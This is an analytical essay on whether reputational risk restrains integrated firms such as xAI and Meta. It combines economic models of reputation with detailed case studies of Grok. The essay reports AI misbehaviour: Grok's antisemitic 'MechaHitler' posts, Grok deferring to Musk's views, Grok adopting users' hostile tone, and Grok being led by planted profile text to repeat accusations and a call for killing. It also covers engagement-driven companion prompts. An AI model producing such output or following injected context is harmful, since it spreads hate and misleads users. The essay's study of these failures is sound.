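# Integrated firms that tolerate reputational damage: xAI's Grok and Meta's companion chatbots

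## How reputation is supposed to restrain a company with many products

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. It later produced sexualized images of real people. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had internal rules that allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Each company sells many products under one owner. People in the AI industry have often expected such companies to be more careful than those with a single product, because a scandal in one product can hurt all the others.

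That expectation rests on what might be called a reputational brake, meaning that a company holds back because a scandal would drive away customers, partners, staff or investors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a well-known version of this argument on Twitter in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote that established companies have "less to gain and more to lose than cash-hungry startups" when they release public demos with major flaws. Fast Company Middle East's *Why Meta's Yann LeCun isn't buying the AI doomer narrative* treats the tweet partly as a dig at OpenAI and partly as a nudge to LeCun's own bosses. LeCun had to explain why neither Google nor Meta had anything like ChatGPT on the market. Carpenter (2023), in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'*, reported that many observers gave the same reason for Google's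 slowness.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) makes a milder version of the argument. It lists reputation among the incentives to develop AI safely, because a good reputation probably helps a company attract talent and customers, and safe development lowers the risk that a large incident will damage that reputation. It also warns that companies may become more profit-driven as the money at stake grows.

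In LeCun's sentence, "less to gain" matters as much as "more to lose", though it tends to get less attention. In early 2023 a chatbot was a sideline for Meta, so the company gave up little by holding one back. A company that has come to see AI as its main business has more to gain from releasing one, even if it has as much to lose as before.

### What the two companies own

xAI started in 2023 as a separate company. On 28 March 2025 it bought X, the former Twitter, which Musk had acquired in 2022. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite-internet company, bought xAI. The dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 1 June 2026 ahead of a planned sale of shares to the public. SpaceX restated its past accounts to include xAI and X, because the mergers had joined companies under common control. Musk, in other words,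 already ran the lot. SpaceX later renamed the AI business SpaceX Super Intelligence, but it was xAI when the July 2025 posts appeared, and the old name is the clearer one.

In July 2025 xAI owned a social network that a Grok scandal could hurt, but Musk's rocket and satellite business belonged to a different company with different co-investors. Since February 2026 the same shareholders have owned the AI, social media and space businesses, though the filing also describes a class of shares with ten votes each that would give Musk control of shareholder decisions.

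Meta began as Facebook, which Mark Zuckerberg launched in 2004. The company bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and renamed itself Meta in 2021. Nearly all of its revenue comes from advertising. It trains its own AI models and has built chatbots into its apps. Some are companion chatbots, which have a persona and are designed for friendship, flirtation or emotional talk.

xAI and Meta are both integrated firms, meaning that each owns several layers or lines of business around its AI: data centres, models, apps and a social network where the results appear.

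### Why repeat custom rewards quality

The economic theory of reputation starts with a buyer who cannot judge a product before paying for it and a seller whose promise of quality no court will enforce. The seller therefore needs some other reason to make the product well.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argue that a seller stays honest only if it stands to lose something on later sales. In their model, buyers share what they know at no cost, so a firm that passes off one batch of poor goods as good ones never again sells anything on trust. This is the harshest punishment a market can impose, but a firm charging the normal competitive price will still cheat. That price only just covers the cost of good production, so an honest firm earns no surplus and loses nothing when its customers leave. Honesty pays only if the price is far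 enough above cost that the firm earns a steady extra income that it would lose by cheating.

If a firm earns a surplus of H from each period of honest trade and takes C from one period of cheating, and the interest rate per period is r, then honest trade forever is worth H/r today and a single period of cheating is worth C/(1 + r). The firm stays honest as long as C/H is below (1 + r)/r. At 5% interest that threshold is 21, so cheating pays only if it brings in more than 21 periods' worth of honest surplus. A profitable firm with a long future therefore has a strong reason to behave, while a firm with thin margins, or one that expects to be gone in a year, has very little.

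Carl Shapiro worked out how large the surplus has to be. In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, Shapiro (1983) says the extra price on good products stops sellers from cutting quality before buyers notice and repays them for the cost of building a good name. The derivation is easiest to follow in an earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980). If a product costs 10 to make well and 6 to make badly, and interest is again 5%, the premium must equal the interest rate times the saving from shoddy work, which is 5% of 4, or 0.20. At a price of 10.20, a seller who cheats makes 4.20 once and leaves the market. A seller who stays honest earns 0.20 now and in every later period, which is also worth 4.20 today. At any lower price, a seller earns more by cheating, which Shapiro calls milking the reputation.

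Shapiro then considers buyers who are slow to notice a drop in quality. If they take ten periods, a seller who cheats profits for ten periods, and the premium needed to keep the seller honest rises from 0.20 to about 2.50. The premium also rises when buyers forgive easily or when a defect is hard to see even after purchase. Shapiro gives a safety feature as an example of the latter.

That example applies fairly well to chatbots. Grok answers in public on X, where anyone can screenshot a bad reply within minutes. A companion chatbot talks to one person in private, and outsiders may not learn for months what it has been saying, so reputation probably restrains a company less on the private product.

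Klein and Leffler assume that managers care only about maximising wealth and place no value on honesty for its own sake. They also treat quality as a single scale on which every buyer prefers more. But a person who controls a company may want things from it other than money, and some chatbot users think fewer safeguards make a better product.

### Why a shared name works as a bond

The discussion so far has assumed a firm with one product. In *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality*, Wernerfelt (1988) analyzed what happens when a firm puts an established name on a new product. If buyers find that the new product is bad, they may conclude that the old one is bad too. By using the name, the firm has in effect posted a bond, a sum it forfeits if the new product disappoints, and buyers can trust the new product because the bond is large. Applied to AI, this is a formal version of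 LeCun's "more to lose" argument. Economists call damage or benefit that passes from one product to another a spillover.

*Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality* (Hakenes and Peitz, 2004) lets the firm choose how good its products are, which brings the theory closer to a company deciding how many safeguards to build. In the model, buyers detect a bad product with a fixed probability after one period, and the firm has one more period of sales to lose. If that probability is 30%, a firm with a single product will make it well only if doing so costs less than 30% of what a customer would pay for it in one period. If the firm sells two products under one name and skimps on both, buyers have a 51% chance of catching at least one, and they then desert both. Leaving aside the cost of building the brand, the firm will therefore make both products well as long as the cost for each is below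 51% of what a customer would pay. The shared name changes the firm's behaviour only when that cost is between 30% and 51%, because at lower costs the firm would have made good products anyway, and at higher costs it skimps despite the shared name.

This mechanism works only if buyers of one product might also buy the other, or are at least in contact with people who might. Hakenes and Peitz point out that a shared brand is meaningless without any such overlap. A teenager on Instagram and an adult on Facebook may be in touch, but an airline that buys satellite internet from SpaceX is much less likely to be in contact with an X user who plays with Grok's image tool.

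The effect appears in shopping data when products share a name and customers. Hakenes and Peitz cite research on toothpaste and toothbrushes in which buyers' expectations of the two moved closely together when both carried the same brand. Rasmusen (2016) describes an earlier study of a product that failed after borrowing an established brand name. People who already bought the parent brand then bought less of it. These are cheap household goods that shoppers can easily switch. Someone whose friends are all on WhatsApp cannot switch so easily, so the toothpaste result may overstate how much a chatbot scandal would reduce WhatsApp use.

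A firm with a good reputation may also choose to risk it. Cabral, in *Stretching firm and brand reputation* (2000), starts with Canon, which became known for cameras and in the 1970s put its name on photocopiers. Bad photocopiers would have hurt the camera business, an effect Cabral calls feedback. In Cabral's model, a firm with a strong reputation keeps its name off a new product that is marginal to its business, but uses the name and accepts the risk to the old business when most of the profit will come from the new product. The parallel with AI is loose, because firms in the model choose only which name to put on a product and cannot change its quality. Still, the model suggests why a company could become less cautious about chatbots once it expects them to earn more than its old products, even if those products are as valuable as ever.

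Integration might also strengthen reputational restraint by changing who bears the losses from an accident. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company makes a language model and several competing companies build products on it. The product companies suffer the reputational losses when something goes wrong. The model maker earns only the fees it negotiates with each of them, so it captures only part of the benefit of its spending on safety and may spend too little. The paper does not analyse a merged company, but it fairly directly implies that a firm that both makes the model and runs the app would keep all of the benefit of the safeguards it pays for. On this reasoning, xAI and Meta should have been more careful than a company that only rents out a model. The analysis covers everyday failures such as toxic output and bad advice, which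 include these two cases, and leaves out catastrophic risks.

### What scandals have actually cost

Theory predicts the direction of the effect, but estimating its size requires studying companies caught doing something wrong. The two best-known measurements support opposite conclusions.

In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied all 585 companies that US authorities pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002, following the cases until November 2005. They measured how far each company's market value fell on news of the misconduct and divided the fall into three parts. The first is a correction to shares that had been overpriced on false figures, and the second is the expected cost of fines and lawsuits. They attribute the rest to lost reputation, because investors, customers and suppliers will demand better terms or go elsewhere.

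On average, the companies lost 38% of their market value. Correcting the inflated value accounted for 24.5% of that loss, legal penalties for 8.8%, and lost reputation for 66.6%. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, plus $0.36 in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation. The reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties, which averaged $23.5 million per company. Companies that relied more on unwritten understandings with their trading partners lost more, as Klein and Leffler's theory predicts.

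The reputational loss in these figures is what remains after subtracting the other two parts, so it absorbs any error in estimating them. The sample also includes only companies that the authorities caught, so it measures the losses that followed exposure but cannot by itself show how many firms the prospect of such losses deterred. Even with a generous allowance for error, though, these firms lost far more in the market than they did through the courts.

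The findings for pollution were quite different. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, concluded that the law does most to discipline polluters and lost reputation does very little. Mirova, an asset manager, gives the figures in a summary of the same title. The three economists collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured each company's abnormal return, the movement in its share price beyond what the general market would explain, over the two days around the first press report. Share values fell by an average of 1.69% on news of an allegation and 1.58% on news of formal charges. The economists then compared the losses with the legal penalties, which they could document in 148 cases. In those cases the penalties averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, while the shares fell by only 0.62%. Because shareholders lost no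 more than the penalties, there was no remaining loss to attribute to reputation. When the economists excluded cases that first reached the press at settlement, about a fifth of the loss appeared to be reputational, but that share was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the original finding and then repeated the analysis on newer data. Share prices fell by less in the newer data, and the reputational penalty was again too small to distinguish from zero. The newer data matter because the original sample ends in 2000, before social media and before many investors screened for environmental conduct, so its result might not have applied to later years.

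The usual explanation for the contrast is who gets hurt. False financial accounts deceive a company's counterparties, such as investors, lenders and customers, who can protect themselves by withdrawing their business. A polluted river harms people downstream who may never have bought anything from the factory and so have no business to withdraw. The factory's customers, meanwhile, still get the same product at the same price. Markets punish this third-party harm far less than harm to counterparties.

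Much of the harm from chatbots falls on third parties. A woman whose photograph a stranger feeds into Grok need not be a customer of xAI, and the stranger, who is a customer, got what he asked for. If the pollution result carries over, reputation should do almost nothing to restrain the company in her case, and the law would have to protect her instead. A child who talks to a Meta chatbot is harder to classify. The child uses the product and can leave, or a parent can insist on it, but the child pays nothing, and the advertisers who do pay have lost nothing themselves. The antisemitic posts hurt people both on X and off it, and they appeared on a network that sells advertising. Advertisers who dislike appearing near such posts can stop buying, so reputation can restrain the company more in that case, provided that they care enough.

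### When the brake holds

One inequality is enough to put these pieces together. The brake holds, and the company keeps its safeguards, when

w × p × (L + s × R) > G + a

The right side is what the company gains from being lax. G is the gain from weak safeguards: a faster launch, more users, longer conversations, and lower costs. The older models don't include a, the further gain from an audience that likes the controversy.

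The left side is what the company stands to lose. L is the loss in the product itself if the misconduct is exposed, R is the value of all the company's other products, and s is the share of R that the scandal would destroy through spillover. p is the chance of exposure, and w is the weight that the decision-maker gives to the loss. For Klein and Leffler's wealth-maximiser, w is 1. It is lower if the decision-maker underestimates the loss, does not mind it much, or wants something else more. It could also exceed 1, say for a hired executive who would lose their job over a scandal that shareholders would barely notice. Fines and bans are not reputational losses, but one can add them to L.

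Suppose, with invented numbers, that G is 100, p is 50%, L is 60, R is 2,000, s is 10%, w is 1 and a is zero. A scandal would cost the company 60 in the product and 200 elsewhere, or 260 in all. At a probability of 50%, the expected cost is 130. That is more than G, so the company holds back. The table changes one value at a time.

| Case | Expected loss, as weighed | Gain | Does the brake hold? |
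|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 130 | 100 | Yes |
| Same chatbot, no other products (R = 0) | 30 | 100 | No |
| Decision-maker discounts the loss (w = 0.7) | 91 | 100 | No |
| Audience likes the controversy (a = 40) | 130 | 140 | No |
| Little spillover (s = 2%) | 50 | 100 | No |

The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate anything about xAI or Meta. The second row is LeCun's startup, which launches because it has only its own product to lose. It differs from the big company only in the term s × R, and a large R does little to restrain the big company if s is small. Doubling R to 4,000 with spillover at 2% still gives an expected loss of only 70.

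A small change in one starting number can also be enough to stop reputation from restraining the company. With the others unchanged, this happens once w drops below about 0.77, spillover below 7%, or the chance of exposure below about 38%. An observer who knows only that a company is big and has many products knows R, but can't tell from R alone whether reputation will restrain it.

### Deterrence and correction

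Concern for its reputation can restrain a company before or after a scandal. Managers who foresee a scandal may stop a launch (deterrence), and managers already facing one may withdraw or repair the product (correction). People who say that reputation "worked" often mean correction, but the claim that integrated firms are careful is about deterrence.

A company can fail to hold back a risky product and then withdraw it quickly after exposure, with the same priorities throughout. For the decision-maker with w at 0.7, exposure is only a possibility before launch, so the loss weighs 91 against a gain of 100 and the company releases the product. Once a newspaper reports on it, p is 1. If a quick retreat can still avert the damage, the loss now weighs 182, and the company pulls the product within days. The decision also reverses in the version with the controversy-loving audience, where the loss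 weighs 260 against a gain of 140. With spillover at 2%, the loss and gain are both 100, and the company could go either way. A fast apology is therefore poor evidence that a company was careful beforehand, because a company that gambled on not getting caught would be expected to apologize quickly.

The difference is large for the people harmed, because switching off the tool that made a sexualized image of a real person does not remove copies already in circulation.

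Meta had been through a smaller version of this before LeCun's tweet. In the summer of 2022 it released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that was at times offensive and conspiracy-minded, and that autumn it released Galactica, a language model for science that produced false information and citations. Galactica's demo came down after three days, a plain case of correction. Carpenter thought it no coincidence that Meta had since been quiet about putting generative AI into Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, which looks like deterrence. But according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls ChatGPT "not particularly innovative"*, LeCun said that the Galactica team itself decided to take the demo down, to protect its members' mental health, and that neither management nor the press office interfered. If that is right, the pressure that led to the withdrawal fell on a few researchers who were tired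 of the abuse, and it did not require any action by customers or investors.

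## How changes to Grok's instructions produced extremist posts in 2025

Twice within eight weeks, in May and July 2025, Grok repeatedly made extremist claims in its replies on X. Reputation would be most likely to restrain xAI there, because Grok's mistakes appear in public under the company's own brand. xAI attributed both failures to the instructions its software gives the model, rather than to the trained model itself.

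### How Grok writes a reply

X users can question Grok by replying to someone else's post with "@grok" and a question, often just "is this true?". xAI's software then gives the model the question, posts from the thread, and the system prompt, which is xAI's standing instructions for the chatbot. The model, whose general habits come from training on a huge body of writing that includes posts on X, generates an answer, and the software posts it from Grok's account.

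No person approves Grok's answers before they are published. *Fact-check?* (2026), which covers 30,390 questions to Grok, puts the median delay between question and answer at 59 seconds, too short for staff to review each one. xAI said in a statement of 12 July 2025, reproduced on the Dutch page *Groks instructies*, that once Grok is running, the company relies on monitoring by technical staff and feedback from users, both of which come after publication.

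Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 of these exchanges from March to May 2025. They found that 79.8% of the questions were replies inside an existing thread, so Grok usually joins an ongoing argument, and its input includes what people have already written there. Most of the answers reached very few people, so a bad one may go unnoticed until someone shares it more widely.

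The system prompt is the easiest part of a chatbot to change. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that a new prompt can alter a chatbot's behavior quickly, without a full update of the model. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, told Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, that a single sentence in the prompt can fundamentally change how these systems respond.

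Users can also change how Grok behaves without any change to its instructions. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) gathered more than a million posts from conversations involving Grok between March and October 2025 and read the replies that a toxicity filter had flagged. In most of these cases, a user had asked Grok to play a character, or had sworn at it and Grok had sworn back. One user asked Grok to translate a message of sympathy about floods in Nepal in the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words added, and Grok did. That reply was fairly harmless, but a model that adopts a user's manner so readily can also adopt more harmful language or views.

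### The edits of February and May

The prompt first caused public trouble in February 2025, when users who asked Grok to show its reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, and xAI removed the line. Willison reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that Babuschkin also wrote that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so users could see what it was asking Grok to do.

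On 14 May, in answers to questions about baseball, animals and taxes, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, the unfounded claim that there is an organized campaign to kill white farmers. When one user asked whether a pitcher's reported pay was accurate, Grok replied about farm attacks without mentioning baseball. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that the change had bypassed the company's code review.

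In the same month, Grok posted that it was skeptical of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. xAI blamed the same unauthorized change, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). Sixteen members of Congress from both parties signed the letter, and Senator John Hickenlooper's office published it.

xAI made three promises in response, which The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* lists. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, tighten the review of prompt changes, and set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock. These were sensible measures. They also mean that by the end of May xAI knew how much damage one edit could do and how quickly the press would notice, which makes July a better test of the company's caution than May.

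### July 2025

Musk had long complained that Grok was too left-wing. In June 2025, after a user objected to Grok's answer that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On 21 June he asked X users for politically incorrect but factually true statements to use in training. The replies that Czopek examined included claims that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths.

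On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Two days later the company added lines to the prompt telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated.

A separate update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. It ran for 16 hours.

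During those hours a troll account with a Jewish-sounding name posted that children who had died in a Texas flood were "future fascists". When users asked Grok about the post, it tied the surname to hatred of white people and named Adolf Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with the problem. It defended the choice by describing the camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", a name from a video game. According to the letter from Congress, Grok repeated a phrase neo-Nazis use about Jews more than 100 times in an hour. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that Grok made some of the Nazi references without prompting from users.

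xAI says it noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July. It switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 p.m., so at least three hours passed between the discovery and the shutdown. Soon afterwards Grok's account announced that xAI was deleting the posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", in the words that Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quotes. The wording suggests that until then no adequate filter had stood between the model and the public.

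xAI released its next model, Grok 4, on 9 July as planned. Fortune (2025) reported that it came without the safety report that leading AI companies usually publish with a new model; xAI's model card is dated 20 August, six weeks later. The apology appeared late on the night of 11 July. By then Turkey had blocked some of Grok's content.

### Two explanations from one company

xAI's statement put the cause in "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", independent of the underlying model. The update had added a set of old instructions that the company no longer meant to use. To find out which of them mattered, staff ran ablations, which means removing parts of the text and checking whether the behavior persists. They blamed three instructions. Grok was not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". It was to understand the tone, context and language of a post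 and reflect them in its reply, and it was to answer like a human and keep things engaging. Together, xAI said, these led Grok to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, hate speech included.

Musk gave different explanations. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. On 12 July, the day of the company's statement, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative reproduces that post and another from the next day, in which Musk complained that the internet held a mountain of left-wing nonsense, a much smaller mountain of right-wing nonsense, and not much in the middle.

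The two accounts can both be true. xAI was explaining what triggered the posts, and its evidence is fairly good, because the trouble started after the update and no other service that used a Grok model was affected. Musk was explaining why the model was so easily triggered. If its training text does cluster at two extremes, an instruction that steers it away from one may push it to the other. Ablations can't rule this out, because they show that Grok behaved badly with the three instructions and better without them, but not how another company's model would have behaved with the same instructions.

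xAI's account also leaves an earlier question open. A software error can explain why retired instructions came back. It doesn't explain why someone at xAI had once thought them suitable for a chatbot that posts in public. "Keep it engaging" has an obvious commercial purpose, and by xAI's own analysis the wish to engage users is part of what went wrong.

The company also did not say whether it had tested the update. It described elaborate checks before a new model goes live on X, including tests against the range of personalities found there. Checks built mainly for new models may have missed a change to the code around the model.

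### What the published prompts can settle

Outsiders can check part of this because of xAI's promise in May. The published files show that xAI deliberately added the "politically incorrect" line two days before the posts. The files also make experiments possible. New York Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, under the successive prompts that xAI had published.

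FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes a summary saying that by 11 July the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. About a third of the answers, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. The reporters also tested a business version that runs without these instructions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that this version gave more neutral answers, close to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Much of Grok's political slant therefore comes from the prompt, but the prompt is an imprecise way to steer Grok, since some answers moved in the opposite direction from the one Musk wanted.

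The published prompt files are not enough to determine what caused the posts of 8 July. As Willison pointed out, the sentence about offending the politically correct does not appear anywhere in their history. Staff copied prompts to GitHub by hand and never posted the text given to the model during those 16 hours, although xAI had promised in May that the public could review every prompt change.

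Some of the retired text also appeared in the prompt that xAI released in May. Techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* shows that this prompt described Grok as "extremely skeptical", and the same words appear in the July set. This makes the story that old instructions returned by mistake more believable. But outsiders have only xAI's word for where the sentences it blamed came from and how long Grok had used them.

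### The case for a less filtered chatbot

Musk's reasons for building Grok this way deserve to be considered separately from what happened in July. Even Grok's critics accept that every chatbot reflects somebody's preferences. A company that trains its chatbot to defer to newspapers and official bodies will pass on those sources' mistakes, and most users will never learn that the company made that choice for them. A chatbot that avoids true statements because they offend people gives its worst answers on the questions where a straight answer is hardest to get elsewhere.

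Musk also makes an argument about safety. *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) quotes him comparing AI to a "super-genius child" that will one day outsmart its parents, but that they can still raise to be "truthful and honorable". On this view, a powerful system that has learned to distort the truth to be polite is much more dangerous than an occasional offensive post.

xAI has put a softer version into its documents. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes training the model to refuse requests with a clear intent to break the law "without over-refusing sensitive or controversial queries". There was some outside support for the claim of balance, too. Fox News cites an early 2025 report by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that ranked Grok a close second to Gemini on political bias. That was before the changes of July.

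The principle of following the evidence even if the answer offends is more persuasive than the way xAI applied it, because the phrase "politically incorrect" favors one political side. The Times asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics under the 16 May prompt but named the left under the July prompt, though no new finding about political violence explains the change.

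Grok's record on accuracy is no better. Bobek and colleagues cite research in which Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers only about 54% of the time. Grok also doesn't make it easy for readers to check its answers without fact-checkers, whom Musk might dismiss as part of the establishment he distrusts. In the data behind *Fact-check?*, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. xAI's standard for honesty is also surprisingly low. Its December 2025 safety framework requires a model to have a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, before release (xAI, 2025).

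Shortly after its release, Grok 4 was found to search for Musk's posts before answering contentious questions. xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own, so it looked up what the company or Musk might have said. On 15 July, xAI instructed Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok (Willison, 2025). Musk's control over Grok has limits. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) describes the chatbot publicly criticizing Musk for his dealings with another X user.

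### What xAI changed

After the July posts, xAI deleted the old instructions, ran simulations of the threads that had triggered the worst replies, and added monitoring and new checks before release. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" that followed the posts, and gave that as its answer. xAI instructed the model not to trust outside sources about its identity. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces the Grok 4 prompt, which also has a rule to reject any vulgar earlier output by Grok that turns up in a search.

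The same prompt still contains the permission to be politically incorrect. xAI had removed the line from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts, but Grok 4's prompt included it, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reported. If the company's account is right, the update of 7 July was an accident, and nobody weighed the scandal against the gain because nobody foresaw it. Concern for its reputation could only have helped earlier, by persuading xAI to spend more on tests and alarms. But xAI decided to keep the permission while the scandal was still in the news, which makes this the most useful detail in the episode for judging how far reputation restrains the company. xAI may reasonably have judged that the line was harmless once the other three instructions were gone, but it still accepted the risk of keeping it.

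xAI took a similar approach in its December 2025 framework, which describes Grok's public use on X as a form of real-world evaluation where staff watch for risks and respond quickly. Public exposure helps outsiders find faults, but under this plan X users encounter each new failure before xAI corrects it.

### Did it happen again?

The best comparison between chatbots comes from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism. Its *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) draws on more than 25,000 chats that researchers held with six models between August and October 2025, after xAI's repairs. The chats covered 37 topics across anti-Jewish bias, anti-Zionist bias and extremism, in five forms ranging from survey questions to document summaries and the interpretation of images. The researchers tried to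 behave like ordinary users. In one test, they asked for a summary of an article denying the Holocaust and for talking points in its support. Models scored higher for refusing and explaining why than for complying. JNS's *'Early enough' to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem* gives the scores out of 100.

| Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | 80 |
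| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 57 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini | Google | 49 |
| Llama | Meta | 31 |
| Grok | xAI | 21 |

Grok came last by ten points, months after the faulty code was removed, which supports Musk's suspicion that part of the problem lay deeper than the prompt. Google, Meta and xAI took the bottom three places, though all three own large businesses that a chatbot scandal could hurt. If concern for reputation made integrated firms more cautious, the ranking should have been closer to the reverse. Six models are far too few to prove anything, however, and only one point separates Gemini from DeepSeek.

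The index has weaknesses. Its overall score combines anti-Zionism and antisemitism, which Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Was the Henry Ford* argues are different things. The scoring also penalizes any chatbot designed to refuse less, as xAI intended Grok to be. This only partly excuses Grok, since a chatbot that seeks the truth should at least mention that Holocaust denial is false. The ADL also measured how well models push back against hateful material, not how often they post it unasked, which was the failure in July.

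Migliarini and colleagues' collection period includes 8 July 2025, but their filter flagged only 366 replies, or 0.09% of Grok's output, and classed none of them as an attack on anyone's identity. The archive omits deleted posts, as the researchers acknowledge, so the true rate is higher by an unknown amount.

Individual cases recurred. In November 2025 Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'* reports that the post was still up two days later and had a million views. Grok later corrected itself and described the post as deleted, according to DW. xAI took much longer to act on this single French post than on the flood of posts in July, which had taken it hours. Other chatbots may also be weaker in some languages. ADL research from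 2026, reported in The Jerusalem Post's *ADL*, found that leading chatbots all did worse at rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English.

Some evidence suggests that newer versions of Grok follow their users' views less closely. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports how Grok answered questions about abortion from researchers posing as people with different politics. On the paper's opinion scale, answers to "strongly liberal" users averaged 9.24 from Grok 3 in February 2026 and 4.41 from Grok 4.3 in July, while answers to "moderately liberal" users averaged 5.05 from both. Each average is based on a few dozen answers at most, because Grok usually took no position.

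Grok could still be influenced by the material surrounding a question. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported that in August 2026 X users planted false accusations against Musk in their own profiles and then got Grok to repeat them, along with a call for his killing.

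## Sexual content as a selling point for Grok

xAI treated Grok's antisemitic posts as a malfunction and apologized for them late on 11 July 2025. By 14 July it was offering paying subscribers a flirtatious animated companion. The company built Grok's sexual features on purpose, gave them names and charged for some of them, so they are a good place to look for what it hoped to gain from weaker safeguards. That gain is G in the condition for restraint, and a is the further gain from an audience that likes the controversy.

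### From "Unhinged" to "Spicy"

The first of these features, released in February 2025, let premium subscribers talk aloud with Grok 3 and choose its personality. Some personalities were tame, such as a storyteller and a meditation guide. Others swore and shouted, and an adults-only one imitated a phone-sex operator, according to The Decoder. The Decoder also noted that xAI was presenting itself as the "uncensored" alternative in the industry. Fortune (2025) quotes the company's FAQ page, which described the answers in "Unhinged Mode" as "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive".

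That spring xAI also changed how it trained the model. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, drew on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. The company employs hundreds of "AI tutors", who label Grok's answers to improve later ones. It had originally told several teams to skip sexual material, to avoid teaching the chatbot how to produce it. By the summer staff were labeling such material, and xAI had asked them to sign a waiver accepting that the work could cause psychological stress. Meanwhile, Musk was using meetings to promote a new measure of success, "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking with Grok.

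The animated companions suited that measure. Ani is an anime-style young woman whom users can romance, and Rudy is a foul-mouthed red panda. Engadget's *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'* reported that they were available only to paying subscribers. Musk shared a picture of Ani with the comment "This is pretty cool" and called the release a soft launch, according to NDTV's *This Will Sell*. Siddiqui and colleagues found the companions' instructions in the source code of Grok's website. xAI had told Ani to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". The instructions for another companion suggested a fun question or a random story whenever the conversation stalled. Any harm from Ani, perhaps emotional dependence, would fall mainly on the subscriber rather than on a third party.

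On 4 August xAI released Grok Imagine, which makes images and short videos. Access cost $30 a month through SuperGrok, the chatbot's subscription, or $35 through Premium+, a subscription to X (Schwartz, *Grok rolls out AI video creator for X with bonus "spicy" mode*). Users could type a description or upload a picture and get a clip of about six seconds with sound. Musk marketed the tool as "AI Vine", after Twitter's defunct short-video app. "Spicy" was one of four settings for animating an image, alongside "Custom", "Normal" and "Fun". xAI made the tool free for everyone on 7 August. ETCentric's *Grok Imagine from xAI Offers Video Generation, 'Spicy' Mode* quotes Musk's claim that usage was "growing like wildfire", from 14 million images one day to more than 20 million the next.

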